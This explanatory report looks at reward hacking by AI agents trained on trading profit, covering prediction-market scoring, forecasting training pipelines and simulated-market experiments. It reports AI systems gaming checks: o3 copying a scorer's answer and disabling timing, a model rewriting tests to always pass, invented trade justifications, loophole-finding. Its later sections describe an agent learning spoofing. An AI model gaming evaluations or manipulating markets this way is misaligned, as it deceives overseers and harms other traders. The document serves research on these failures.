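# Reward hacking in AI agents trained on trading profits

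## How trading profit can reward a good forecast, and when it does not

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by letting them act, scoring the results and strengthening the behaviour that scored well. A developer who wants a good forecaster can train a system to trade in a market, with its reward equal to the money it gains or loses. The hope is that a trader must know something true about the future to make money for long, so training on profit will produce accurate forecasts and more informative prices. But people also make money in markets by manipulating prices or interfering with the events they bet on, and an AI agent could learn to do the same.

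### From trades to a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract costs 63 cents. A trader who gives the event a 70% chance expects to collect 70 cents per contract, so they buy. Another trader, who puts the chance at 55%, sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until nobody sees enough gain in moving it further. An observer can then read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) collects early evidence that such estimates are good. In 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Market was more accurate than major opinion polls taken at the same time. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

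Many exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If one person offers to buy at 61 cents and another offers to sell at 64, a trade takes place when a newcomer accepts either offer. The probability implied by the offers lies somewhere between the two prices. Fortnow and Sami (2018), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, give two examples from the exchange Intrade in January 2012. The gap for Barack Obama's re-election ran from 53.3% to 53.9%. The gap for whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney ran from 15.1% to 99.0%, so an observer could learn almost nothing from it. Hanson describes the worst case as an event that one person knows something about and everyone else knows they know nothing about. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects what that person knows.

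An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell, so a trader doesn't need to find a partner. A formula computes its prices from the trades so far. The program tends to lose money to people who know more than its current price reflects, and a sponsor covers the loss as payment for their information. Real exchanges mostly don't work this way. Polymarket and Kalshi both run order books (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026, *Who Aggregates Information?*), and US federal regulation bars them from taking a side of any trade, according to *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026). Automated market makers are still worth studying because, with one particular formula, we can calculate exactly what a trader's profit pays for.

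### What the logarithmic rule pays for

The formula grew out of scoring rules, which assign a number to a stated probability based on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). It is proper, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is 0.80 expects a Brier score of 0.16 if they state 0.80, and a worse score of 0.17 if they state 0.70 or 0.90. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but higher scores are better.

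Hanson's idea was to let many people share one scoring rule in sequence. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one, and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Traders can't change the old forecast, so they do best by making the new one score as high as possible, which under a proper rule means stating their true belief. The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the opening one, however many people trade in between. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) argues for the logarithmic version because it keeps bets local, so that a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged.

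The result is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set it out as a trading mechanism. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of contracts sold on each of n outcomes. The cost function is

C(q) = b · ln( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

and a trader who changes the numbers from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i at any moment is

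pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

so the prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b. A larger b means that a trader must buy more contracts to move the price a given distance, and that the sponsor can lose more. If outcome i happens, the sponsor's loss is b times the logarithm of the closing price of i divided by its opening price, as Moshrefi and colleagues derive. No price can go above 1, and n outcomes that start at equal prices each open at 1/n. The loss therefore cannot exceed b ln n.

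In a market with two outcomes, b = 100, and a price of 0.50 on each, the sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.3. Suppose a trader correctly believes that the event has a probability of 0.80. Raising the price to 0.80 requires exp(q/100) = 4, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, so the trader buys 100 ln 4 ≈ 138.6 contracts. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 ≈ $91.6, about 66 cents each, because the price rises as the trader buys. If the event happens, the contracts pay $138.6 and the trader gains $47.0; otherwise the trader loses the full $91.6. The expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about $19.3.

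Stopping short of 0.80, or going past it, earns less on average:

| Price at which the trader stops | Contracts bought | Cost ($) | Gain if the event happens ($) | Expected gain ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 14.8 |

Each of these profits equals b times the change in the price's logarithmic score. If the event happens, the score rises from ln 0.50 to ln 0.80, and 100 times the difference is 47.0. If it does not, the score falls from ln 0.50 to ln 0.20, and 100 times the difference is −91.6. The expected profit of $19.3 is therefore b times the expected improvement in the score. A trader who believed the chance was 0.80 when it was actually 0.50 would make the same purchase and lose $22.3 on average.

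An order book has no such identity, because the winner's money comes from other traders and measures an advantage over them. Zang and colleagues studied 738,393 trades in Polymarket's contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Persistent market makers, accounts that keep offers standing on both sides, made $45,300, while retail accounts lost $66,700. Of the makers' profit, 91.4% came at settlement, when each contract's payout is decided. Zang and colleagues attribute this to the makers holding whichever side retail traders have underpriced, without private knowledge of where Bitcoin is going. If they are right, an agent could earn steadily in such a market by learning how other people misjudge odds, while adding little information about the event itself.

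### What reinforcement learning strengthens

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop now common for large language models. The model writes a group of candidate strategies for the same task, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score, then adjusts the model's weights so that strategies above the average become more probable and those below it less so. When the reward is profit, each candidate is a course of trading and its score is the money it made. The algorithm uses only the amount of money, not how it was made, so it reinforces a run that made $47 from a bookkeeping error in the simulator as strongly as one that made $47 from a sound forecast.

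*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking, for AI agents that use software tools, as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program would time the run and compare the output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the scorer's running code, found the correct answer already computed there, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

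o3 received no reward for its score in that test. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what the model had learned in earlier training. *From Rebound to Remedy* shows the learning as it happens: in that 2026 experiment, a model under reinforcement learning rewrote the function that tested its code, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The experimenters had given it write access to the tests on purpose, to make the hacking easy to study, so the result says little about how often a carefully built environment would allow it.

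Markets have rules as well as scoring code, and Liu and colleagues studied whether a model would find loopholes in rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed, including the US securities rule on planned trading by company insiders. They trained the model by rewarding good outcomes under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators had historically closed. The same model without the training found 53.75% in the same number of attempts, so it already had much of the ability. Training made its search somewhat wider and more precise. Another language model, rather than a real institution, judged what each strategy would achieve.

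Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark where the next best model cheated in about 30%. But in one environment its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour, so low rates should be interpreted with some care. peralice calls the work tentative. How rarely a finished model cheats on other tasks is also weak evidence of how it would behave after further training that rewards the exploit itself.

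### The conditions behind the result

The LMSR calculation links profit to information only for a trader who trades once, cannot affect the event, cannot mislead other traders and has no stake outside the market. An agent that exploits a profit reward violates one of these conditions or earns the profit without adding information, for instance by being the first to trade on news that everyone has already seen.

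Fortnow and Sami state Hanson's result for agents who each trade only once and have no budget limit. The single-trade condition matters because a trader who can return may gain from what others do in the meantime. In a note to the 2003 paper, Hanson sets aside the possibility that one report influences later ones, and with it the profit from trading again. He adds that if the process ever settles at a point where nobody expects further changes, the price there should still be the one each person would report to an ordinary scoring rule. An AI agent that trades all day violates the single-trade condition, which can make misleading others profitable. The agent gains from deceiving another trader only if it can trade again afterwards or profits elsewhere from the false price.

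The worked example also illustrates the other two conditions with numbers. The trader who holds 138.6 contracts is $138.6 better off if the event happens than if it does not. If the event is about to fail and the trader can make it happen for less than that sum, doing so is profitable, and the reward for forecasting the event becomes a reward for causing it. Outside stakes can likewise make it profitable to set a false price. Pushing the price to 0.90 while believing the probability is 0.80 lowers the trader's expected gain from $19.3 to $14.8, an average loss of about $4.4. A campaign that expected even $10 more in donations with its candidate at 90% would still gain overall.

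Hanson adds that for honest reporting to be best, the trader must be risk-neutral, which means indifferent between a gamble and its average value, and must value a dollar the same whether or not the event happens. People often don't meet these conditions. An agent trained to maximise average profit nearly meets them by design, and subtracting a group average from the reward doesn't change that, but converting profits into ranks does. Liu and colleagues rank scores within each group to keep training stable, and a developer might do the same with trading profits. Suppose several runs trade on the same event, which has an 80% chance of happening. Whenever it happens, a run that pushes the price to 0.90 outranks those that stop at 0.80, even though it earns less on average. The reward would then favour overconfidence even without any manipulation.

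### Three measures of information quality

Whether an exploit does damage depends on what one measures. The usual measure is the accuracy of the market price, given by its Brier or logarithmic score. A second is the accuracy of the probability the agent states when asked, scored in the same way. A third is how much of its knowledge the agent reveals, that is, how far its trades and statements move others towards what they would believe if they knew what it knows.

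The measures can differ even when the trader does nothing wrong. Suppose the trader who believes 0.80 can afford to lose only $51.1. Fortnow and Sami explain that in a market with two outcomes, such a trader moves the price straight towards the belief and stops when the money runs out, here at 0.70. If asked for a forecast, the trader would still say 0.80. Under the trader's belief, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and the price has one of 0.17. The trade improves the price's expected logarithmic score by $16.7, about 87% of the $19.3 improvement the trader could have made with enough money.

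*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this sort among language models. Ten copies of one model traded on two-option questions through an LMSR with b = 100. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone. The market's figure had a margin of error of about five points, so the result doesn't establish that trading reduced accuracy, but it shows no benefit from using ten traders. Their errors were too alike, with a correlation of 0.70 between any two traders, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The agents followed a fixed betting rule and were not trained on profit, and the questions concerned known facts, so the experiment is evidence about how prices combine forecasts, not about what a profit reward would teach.

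Skill at forecasting and skill at making money differ in practice too, as the M6 competition highlighted (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*). A profit reward depends only on trades, so an agent that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 has the same expected profit of $19.3 whether it tells its developer 0.80, 0.50 or nothing. But if it announces 0.80 to the other traders before trading, and they believe it, they will move the price there themselves and the $19.3 will go to them.

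## Training on past markets: leaked answers, impossible trades and copied prices

Most developers who train AI forecasters score their predictions instead of having them trade for profit. They take questions from a prediction market after the events have settled, ask the model for a probability, and compare it with the outcome. A developer who wanted to reward profit would probably start from the same records, because training takes thousands of bets and a live market can take months to settle one. But an agent can make money on recorded markets in ways that would not work on a live one, and training would reinforce those methods along with the honest ones.

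### Rewards now in use

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. In a larger run they added 100,000 questions that another model had written from sources such as news articles. The model read headlines from before a given date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score, where lower is better. On 1,265 later questions the best version scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices.

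They estimated what the forecasts were worth in money only after training. They simulated buying one share on every question, choosing the side to which the model gave a higher probability than the last quoted price implied, and added a cent to the cost of each share for fees and slippage. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of about 12%.

Two systems from October 2026 let the model search for its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search a news archive and forecast each event at several dates before it happened, with a reward based on the Brier score at every date. On questions that often had more than two possible answers, its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113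 Polymarket questions while it searched the web. It finished with a score of 0.254, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Afifi and colleagues had picked questions where market prices left the outcome uncertain, and they hid those prices.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded small models for matching the market price instead of the outcome.

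Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on its profit in a prediction market. The nearest evidence comes from stocks, where *Trading-R1* (2025) and *FinWorld* (2025) also describe rewards based on realised returns. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model daily news about Chinese markets and asked it to pick stocks. One version's only reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the index's return and trading costs. Over four later months of Chinese trading, that version returned 37.6% and the untrained model 32.6%. But when a second language model compared the reasons given for the picks with the news, the rate of made-up claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. On US stocks, which were not used in the profit training, the profit-trained version returned 12.6% and the untrained model 16.9%.

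Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised which Chinese stocks did well during training and was inventing justifications for buying them. The returns alone are weak evidence for this. The test covered four months of rising prices, and the untrained model's US return had a standard deviation of four percentage points across runs, about as large as the gap. Luck is less likely to explain the collapse of the stated reasons. That collapse matters for information quality because readers can learn from the agent only through its trades and explanations.

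In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models on the models' own profits, but in simulated games. The traders in those games learned the asset's value before trading, so they had nothing to forecast.

The only profit-trained agents from a prediction market seem to be small neural networks that don't use language. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on the recorded order books of 417 Polymarket contracts. Such agents often learn to stop trading because that avoids losses. In the simulator that Lejmi extended, an earlier agent had chosen not to trade 61% to 98% of the time. When Lejmi removed the option not to trade, the agent moved most of its offers so far from the market price that nobody would take them. Lejmi's redesigned agents traded more, but none of them showed an average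 profit on new markets. Each result comes from one training run. Staying out is the right response to a profit reward if an agent has no advantage over other traders, but an agent that doesn't trade contributes no information to the price.

### Leaked answers

An agent that bets on past events sometimes has access to the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In feature leakage, the evidence given to the forecaster contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during its original training on text.

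Even if only a few answers leak, an agent rewarded for profit could gain more by learning to search for result pages than by learning to forecast. Suppose search results reveal the outcome of one question in ten, and the contracts cost 50 cents. The agent gains 50 cents on each of those questions, or 5 cents per question averaged over all questions. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained earned about 4.1 cents per question by forecasting in their simulation. In a live market, result pages don't exist yet, so the agent would find nothing, or it would mistake a confident prediction for a report of the result and bet heavily on it.

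The choice of questions can also leak the answer. The question "Will the minister resign by December?" can settle in June only if the minister has resigned. A developer who collects settled questions in June will therefore get only the "yes" cases of such questions, and an agent trained on them will learn to buy "yes" whenever it sees this wording. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines that gave the answer away. They describe both checks as steps for the test questions, which protects the measured score, but an agent can still pick up bad habits from leaks in its training questions.

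They took one precaution in training, showing the model each question once, in date order. Repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

The strongest defence is to give the agent a copy of the internet as it stood on the forecast date. Ye and colleagues restricted their model to articles available by that date, and used only events from after the model's release. Levy built a tool that returns a Wikipedia article as it read at a chosen moment. Developers can do the same with archived web pages and price series. The agent then sees something like the ordinary web, except that more requests fail.

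Afifi and colleagues filtered live search results instead. Their system never opens prediction-market sites. It drops pages that carry a later date, then Claude Haiku, a language model, judges whether each remaining page reveals the outcome. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labelled test cases. But training involved about 17,000 attempts at questions, with up to three searches each, and an attempt that found a leak would usually score best in its group, so training would reinforce it. The trained model made fewer searches per question than the untrained one (2.25 instead of 3.8), which is some evidence that it did not learn to look for leaks.

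Filtering also removes legitimate evidence. In one published run, the model had to predict whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected two of the pages the model requested, so the model had to rely largely on material about 2018 and the 2024 election.

### Trades nobody would have accepted

A record of past prices shows what other people paid, which may differ from what the agent could have paid. Suppose a contract last traded at 40 cents, the cheapest current offer is 60 cents, and the agent estimates that the event has a 55% chance. In a simulation that charges the last price plus one cent, the agent pays 41 cents and expects to gain 14. In the real market it would pay 60 and lose 5 on average. An agent trained in this simulation would learn to look for neglected markets with out-of-date prices, especially just after news,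 when the recorded price is least likely to be available. Turtel and colleagues used this kind of simulation only to evaluate a finished model, so their model could not have learned to exploit it.

Replaying the whole order book removes much of this false profit. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) does this with four recorded events from Kalshi, covering Bitcoin, New York's temperature and two American football markets. When the agent posts an offer, it waits in a queue behind those already there. The agent also pays Kalshi's fees, which on a 50-cent contract are 1.75 cents for accepting an offer and 0.44 cents for having its own offer accepted.

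Arora and Malpani ran three simple traders, starting each event with $1,000. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $111 in total, and a program that traded at random lost only $5, mostly because it traded so little. A standard rule that buys when a price falls well below its recent average did best, making $67, including $64 from the Bitcoin event. Four events are too few to establish that the rule works. But a profit reward would have strengthened it, even though it used no information about the events beyond their recent prices.

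A replay still contains offers the agent could not have reached in time. Arora and Malpani do not model the delay between the agent's decision to trade and the order's arrival. An agent could therefore learn to take badly priced offers just before their owners cancelled them, though in a live market faster traders would take them first.

Other traders in a replay also can't react to the agent, because their orders are recorded. In Lejmi's simulator, the agent's orders join the recorded stream and can use up standing offers, but they don't change which orders other people place later. Simpler simulations leave out price impact, which changes the best strategy. In the earlier LMSR example, with a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 80%, the trader could expect to gain at most $19.3. If every contract cost 50 cents regardless of how many the agent bought, buying 1,000 contracts would bring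 an expected gain of $300. In the LMSR market, they would cost $930.7 and bring an expected loss of $130.7.

Without price impact, an agent also has no reason to estimate probabilities precisely. When the price never moves, an agent that believes 55% and one that believes 95% should both buy as much as they can. The one-share simulation has the same problem, since both agents would buy one share at 51 cents and earn the same amount. If a developer used that simulation as a reward, the model would learn whether the price was too high or too low, but not by how much. Researchers have used simulated markets to study what agents learn when their trades do move the price.

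### Copying the market price

Levy rewarded agreement with the market because a single outcome is a noisy training signal. If an event with a one-in-six chance happens, a model that said 100% scores better than one that correctly said 17%. To test how much this noise matters, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. In one run the model learned nearly as much as it did from the real answers, but in another its results were closer to those of a model that got no feedback on correctness.

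Levy therefore used the market prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions as the correct answers for real events. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to those prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't establish whether the small model also became better at predicting events.

People write most about the busiest markets, so a model can match those markets' prices by repeating a published estimate, with little reasoning about the event. Levy's models worked from summaries that another model had compiled from the web, and those summaries could have contained such estimates. Obscure questions have no published consensus to copy, so a model trained this way should do worse on them than its training score suggests. Its best-scoring forecasts would also be the least useful, because they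 would only repeat the market price.

Rewarding outcomes does not prevent copying if the model can see the market price. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, every model they tested scored between 0.186 and 0.215, around the market's own 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Removing the price worsened the leading commercial models' scores by between 0.055 and 0.075 points, and those of the trained and untrained versions of their own model by about 0.04. These differences were several times larger than any effect of training. Afifi and colleagues hide the price because otherwise they would mostly be measuring how well each model copies it.

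Human forecasters have the same incentive to copy. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examine Metaculus, a website that then awarded points for forecasting on many questions. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster there, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median forecast every time. Copied forecasts also make the community's average slower to change, because people seldom return to update them.

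A profit reward discourages copying the market price better than an accuracy score does, because an agent that agrees with the price has nothing to gain from trading and would lose the fee. But a trading agent has to see the price, and one trained without it has not practiced judging how much of its evidence other traders already know. If it estimates a probability of 70% from its research and the market price implies 50%, it may have found something new, or it may have missed something that other traders have read.

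### Reward formulas that favour extreme forecasts

Even with clean data, the way scores are converted into rewards can change which forecasts earn an agent the most. Sempere and Lawsen note that tournaments with prizes for the top few places encourage people to distort their probabilities. Suppose 100 forecasters face ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening. If they all say 80%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of first prize. If one of them instead says 100% for every event, that person wins outright whenever all ten happen, which is about 11% of the time. Yet that person's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.20 instead of 0.16.

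Scoring forecasters on their average also encourages them to skip hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should avoid every event whose chance lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know the chance exactly. Afifi and colleagues removed this incentive by giving their model a reward of 0.55 for not answering, less than the 0.75 it is guaranteed for answering 50%. The share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

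A less obvious distortion comes from group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the training loop described earlier that compares each attempt with its group's average reward. Subtracting the average does no harm to a proper scoring rule. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation, and that step does. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, the model is pushed towards altered probabilities

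q̃(k) = [ q(k) / (σₖ + ε) ] / Σⱼ [ q(j) / (σⱼ + ε) ]

where q(k) is the correct probability of outcome k, σₖ is the spread of the group's scores if k happens, and ε is a small constant.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a model's answers cluster closely around 0.80. Under the Brier score, the group's scores spread four times as widely if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The formula then gives a target of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20/4), or about 0.94. As the answers move up, the imbalance grows and the target moves closer to 1. This happens because dividing by the spread makes the large penalty for a confident mistake count no more than the small gain from a confident success, and successes are four times as common.

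Turtel and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model with the division and no other safeguards. It gave a probability of exactly zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, and 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%. Without the division the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote nonsense. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top-rated outcome was correct. With more than two outcomes, their formula can also flatten a forecast or shift probability among the outcomes.

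The same division would damage a profit reward. Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and the event has an 80% chance, so buying it loses 10 cents on average. In a group of attempts, the agent buys it in half and stays out in the other half. If the event happens, buying earns 10 cents more than staying out, and its adjusted reward after the division is +1. If the event doesn't happen, buying earns 90 cents less, and its adjusted reward is −1. The average adjusted reward for buying is +0.6, so training strengthens a losing trade. In effect, the agent would learn to win often, however large its losses. Sun and colleagues used this version of the formula in *Trade-R1*, which may have affected their results.

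Sun and colleagues also found a problem when they tried to repair the profit reward by multiplying each return by a score from 0 to 1 for how well the news supported the model's reasons. On losing trades this rewarded bad reasons, since halving the score halves the loss. The average score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They interpret this gap as the model evading its penalties, although badly supported trades may simply lose more often. They then changed the formula so that weak reasons shrink gains and enlarge losses, and the average score on losing trades rose to 0.966. The model returned 15.3% on US stocks, still less than the untrained model's 16.9%.

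### Five proper rewards compared

Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the rules differ in how much they reward each improvement. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this difference affects training. They trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on the same 7,076 questions with five proper scores, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the results on 965 further questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

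| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

All five rewards helped. The gap between the logarithmic and Brier rewards is too small to matter, particularly as the main comparison used one training run per reward. Unlike the others, Beta(8,8) left the calibration error almost unchanged.

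Apart from an amount that the forecast can't change, each of these scores equals the profit from buying every contract offered at prices up to the stated probability. The scores differ in how many contracts are offered at each price. The Brier score corresponds to a market with equal numbers at every price, and the logarithmic score to the LMSR, which offers more contracts near 0 and 1. Beta(8,8) corresponds to a market where nearly all the offers are around 50 cents. If the poor result for Beta(8,8) holds up, a profit reward from such a market would teach a model little about the difference between a 2% and a 10% chance.

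The logarithmic row is the closest to a direct test of a profit reward without loopholes. Profit from a single LMSR trade is proportional to the improvement in the logarithmic score, so if every attempt starts from the same price and has enough money, training on profit would reinforce the same answers as training on the score. The result suggests that the profit calculation itself doesn't prevent a model from learning good probabilities. Problems arise when attempts start from different prices or don't have enough money.

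### Skill without profit, and profit without skill

A more accurate forecaster can make less money. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a small language model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, falling or roughly flat, and rewarded it for being correct. It became significantly more accurate than the untrained model but earned a lower return in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version lost 14.8%. The reward took no account of how far the price moved. A trader who gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall.

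By contrast, the model that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained was less accurate than Polymarket's prices but made a simulated profit by betting against them. To profit from a one-share bet, a forecaster only has to be on the correct side of the price. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and the model's forecast is 90%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the market's 0.25, but buying a share at 51 cents still gains 9 cents on average. Almost all the simulated profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. Where the market was very confident, the model did no better than chance.

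An agent's returns can depend as much on how much it stakes as on its forecasts, so they can be a poor measure of forecast quality. Wang and colleagues applied different trading rules to the same recorded forecasts from their Polymarket agent. Staking $10 on every apparent bargain lost 10.7%. Staking more where the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%, because the largest disagreements were often the model's largest errors. Their full system, which rejected doubtful trades, limited risk and varied the stakes, gained 15.9%, but on only 42 trades, so the gain could easily be luck. The forecasts behind all these results had a Brier score of 0.329, considerably worse than answering 50% every time.

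Wang and colleagues keep the forecasts fixed. If a developer trained the forecaster on such a system's profits, the stated probability would become a way to control the size of the bet. Their sizing rule is to bet a quarter of (p − q)/(1 − q) of the available money, where p is the model's forecast and q is the price. With $1,000, a price of 50% and a true chance of 60%, an honest forecast leads to a $50 bet with an expected profit of $10. Raising the forecast to 100% increases the bet to $250 and the expected profit to $50. Unless bet sizes were capped, an agent rewarded for average profit would learn to forecast 100% whenever it estimated that the price was even slightly too low.

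## Moving the price: what learning agents do in simulated markets

In a simulated market, unlike a recorded one, the other traders are programs that react to prices, orders or news, so an agent can profit by influencing what they do. In several experiments, agents whose only goal was profit learned to trade in ways that regulators could penalize a person for. The two main practices are spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see false demand or supply, and the pump and dump, which means pushing a price up through trades or false claims and then selling to those who followed.

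Such an experiment proves less when its designers build in more of the strategy. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds in nearly all of it. Its simulated trader moves around a small grid whose cells represent different holdings of two contracts, and a blocked cell represents a trade that nobody will accept. The trader can use ready-made spoofing actions to move the block out of the way. It can learn when spoofing is worth its costs, but the model assumes that spoofing works.

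### Spoofing learned from ordinary orders

The agent in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) could place only ordinary orders. It traded one stock through an order book alongside 1,010 other programs. Of these, 500 made random offers around a private estimate of the stock's value, 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their private estimate, and ten were fast traders that predicted the next price movement from the offers in the order book.

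Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand to check that the strategy could work in this market. It buys shares, then places bids slightly below the best current bid, where other traders can see them but are unlikely to accept them. The fast traders treat the bids as demand and push the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the bids.

A learning agent then took the spoofer's place. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. Each situation was a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares and whether selling now would meet its profit target. The agent could buy immediately, place bids slightly below the current price, refresh those bids, sell, cancel its orders or do nothing. Its reward was the money gained or lost each time it closed a position, minus a small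 charge for every request it sent to the exchange.

None of these actions is manipulative on its own. But when the agent placed bids while already holding shares, the fast traders raised the price and the agent's next sale earned more. Q-learning credits part of a good result to the actions that preceded it, so the estimated value of bidding while holding shares could rise even though the bids themselves earned nothing. The agent did not need a concept of false demand to learn this.

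A restricted version that could only buy, sell or do nothing made between $382 and $482 a day in four of its five variants and lost $58 in the fifth. After training for ten simulated days, the unrestricted agent averaged between $23,644 and $120,997 a day over ten further days, depending on the size of its bids. The highest of these averages exceeded the $88,985 that Byrd's hand-written spoofer made.

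To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to score sequences of 20 consecutive actions by one trader on a scale from 0 to 1. On examples held back from training, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences. The restricted agent scored almost 0, a hand-written spoofing rule scored 0.842, and the unrestricted agent scored 0.755. "Spoofing" in this experiment therefore means behaviour that resembles Byrd's spoofers closely enough to get a high score.

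With bids of 2,500 shares, the agent made $61,764 a day, while nine of the ten fast traders lost an average of $756,587 each. Based on the averages for all the traders, the agent received less than 1% of what the fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower programs, presumably because they traded with the fast ones at distorted prices. The agent's profit reward gave it no reason to avoid causing these losses.

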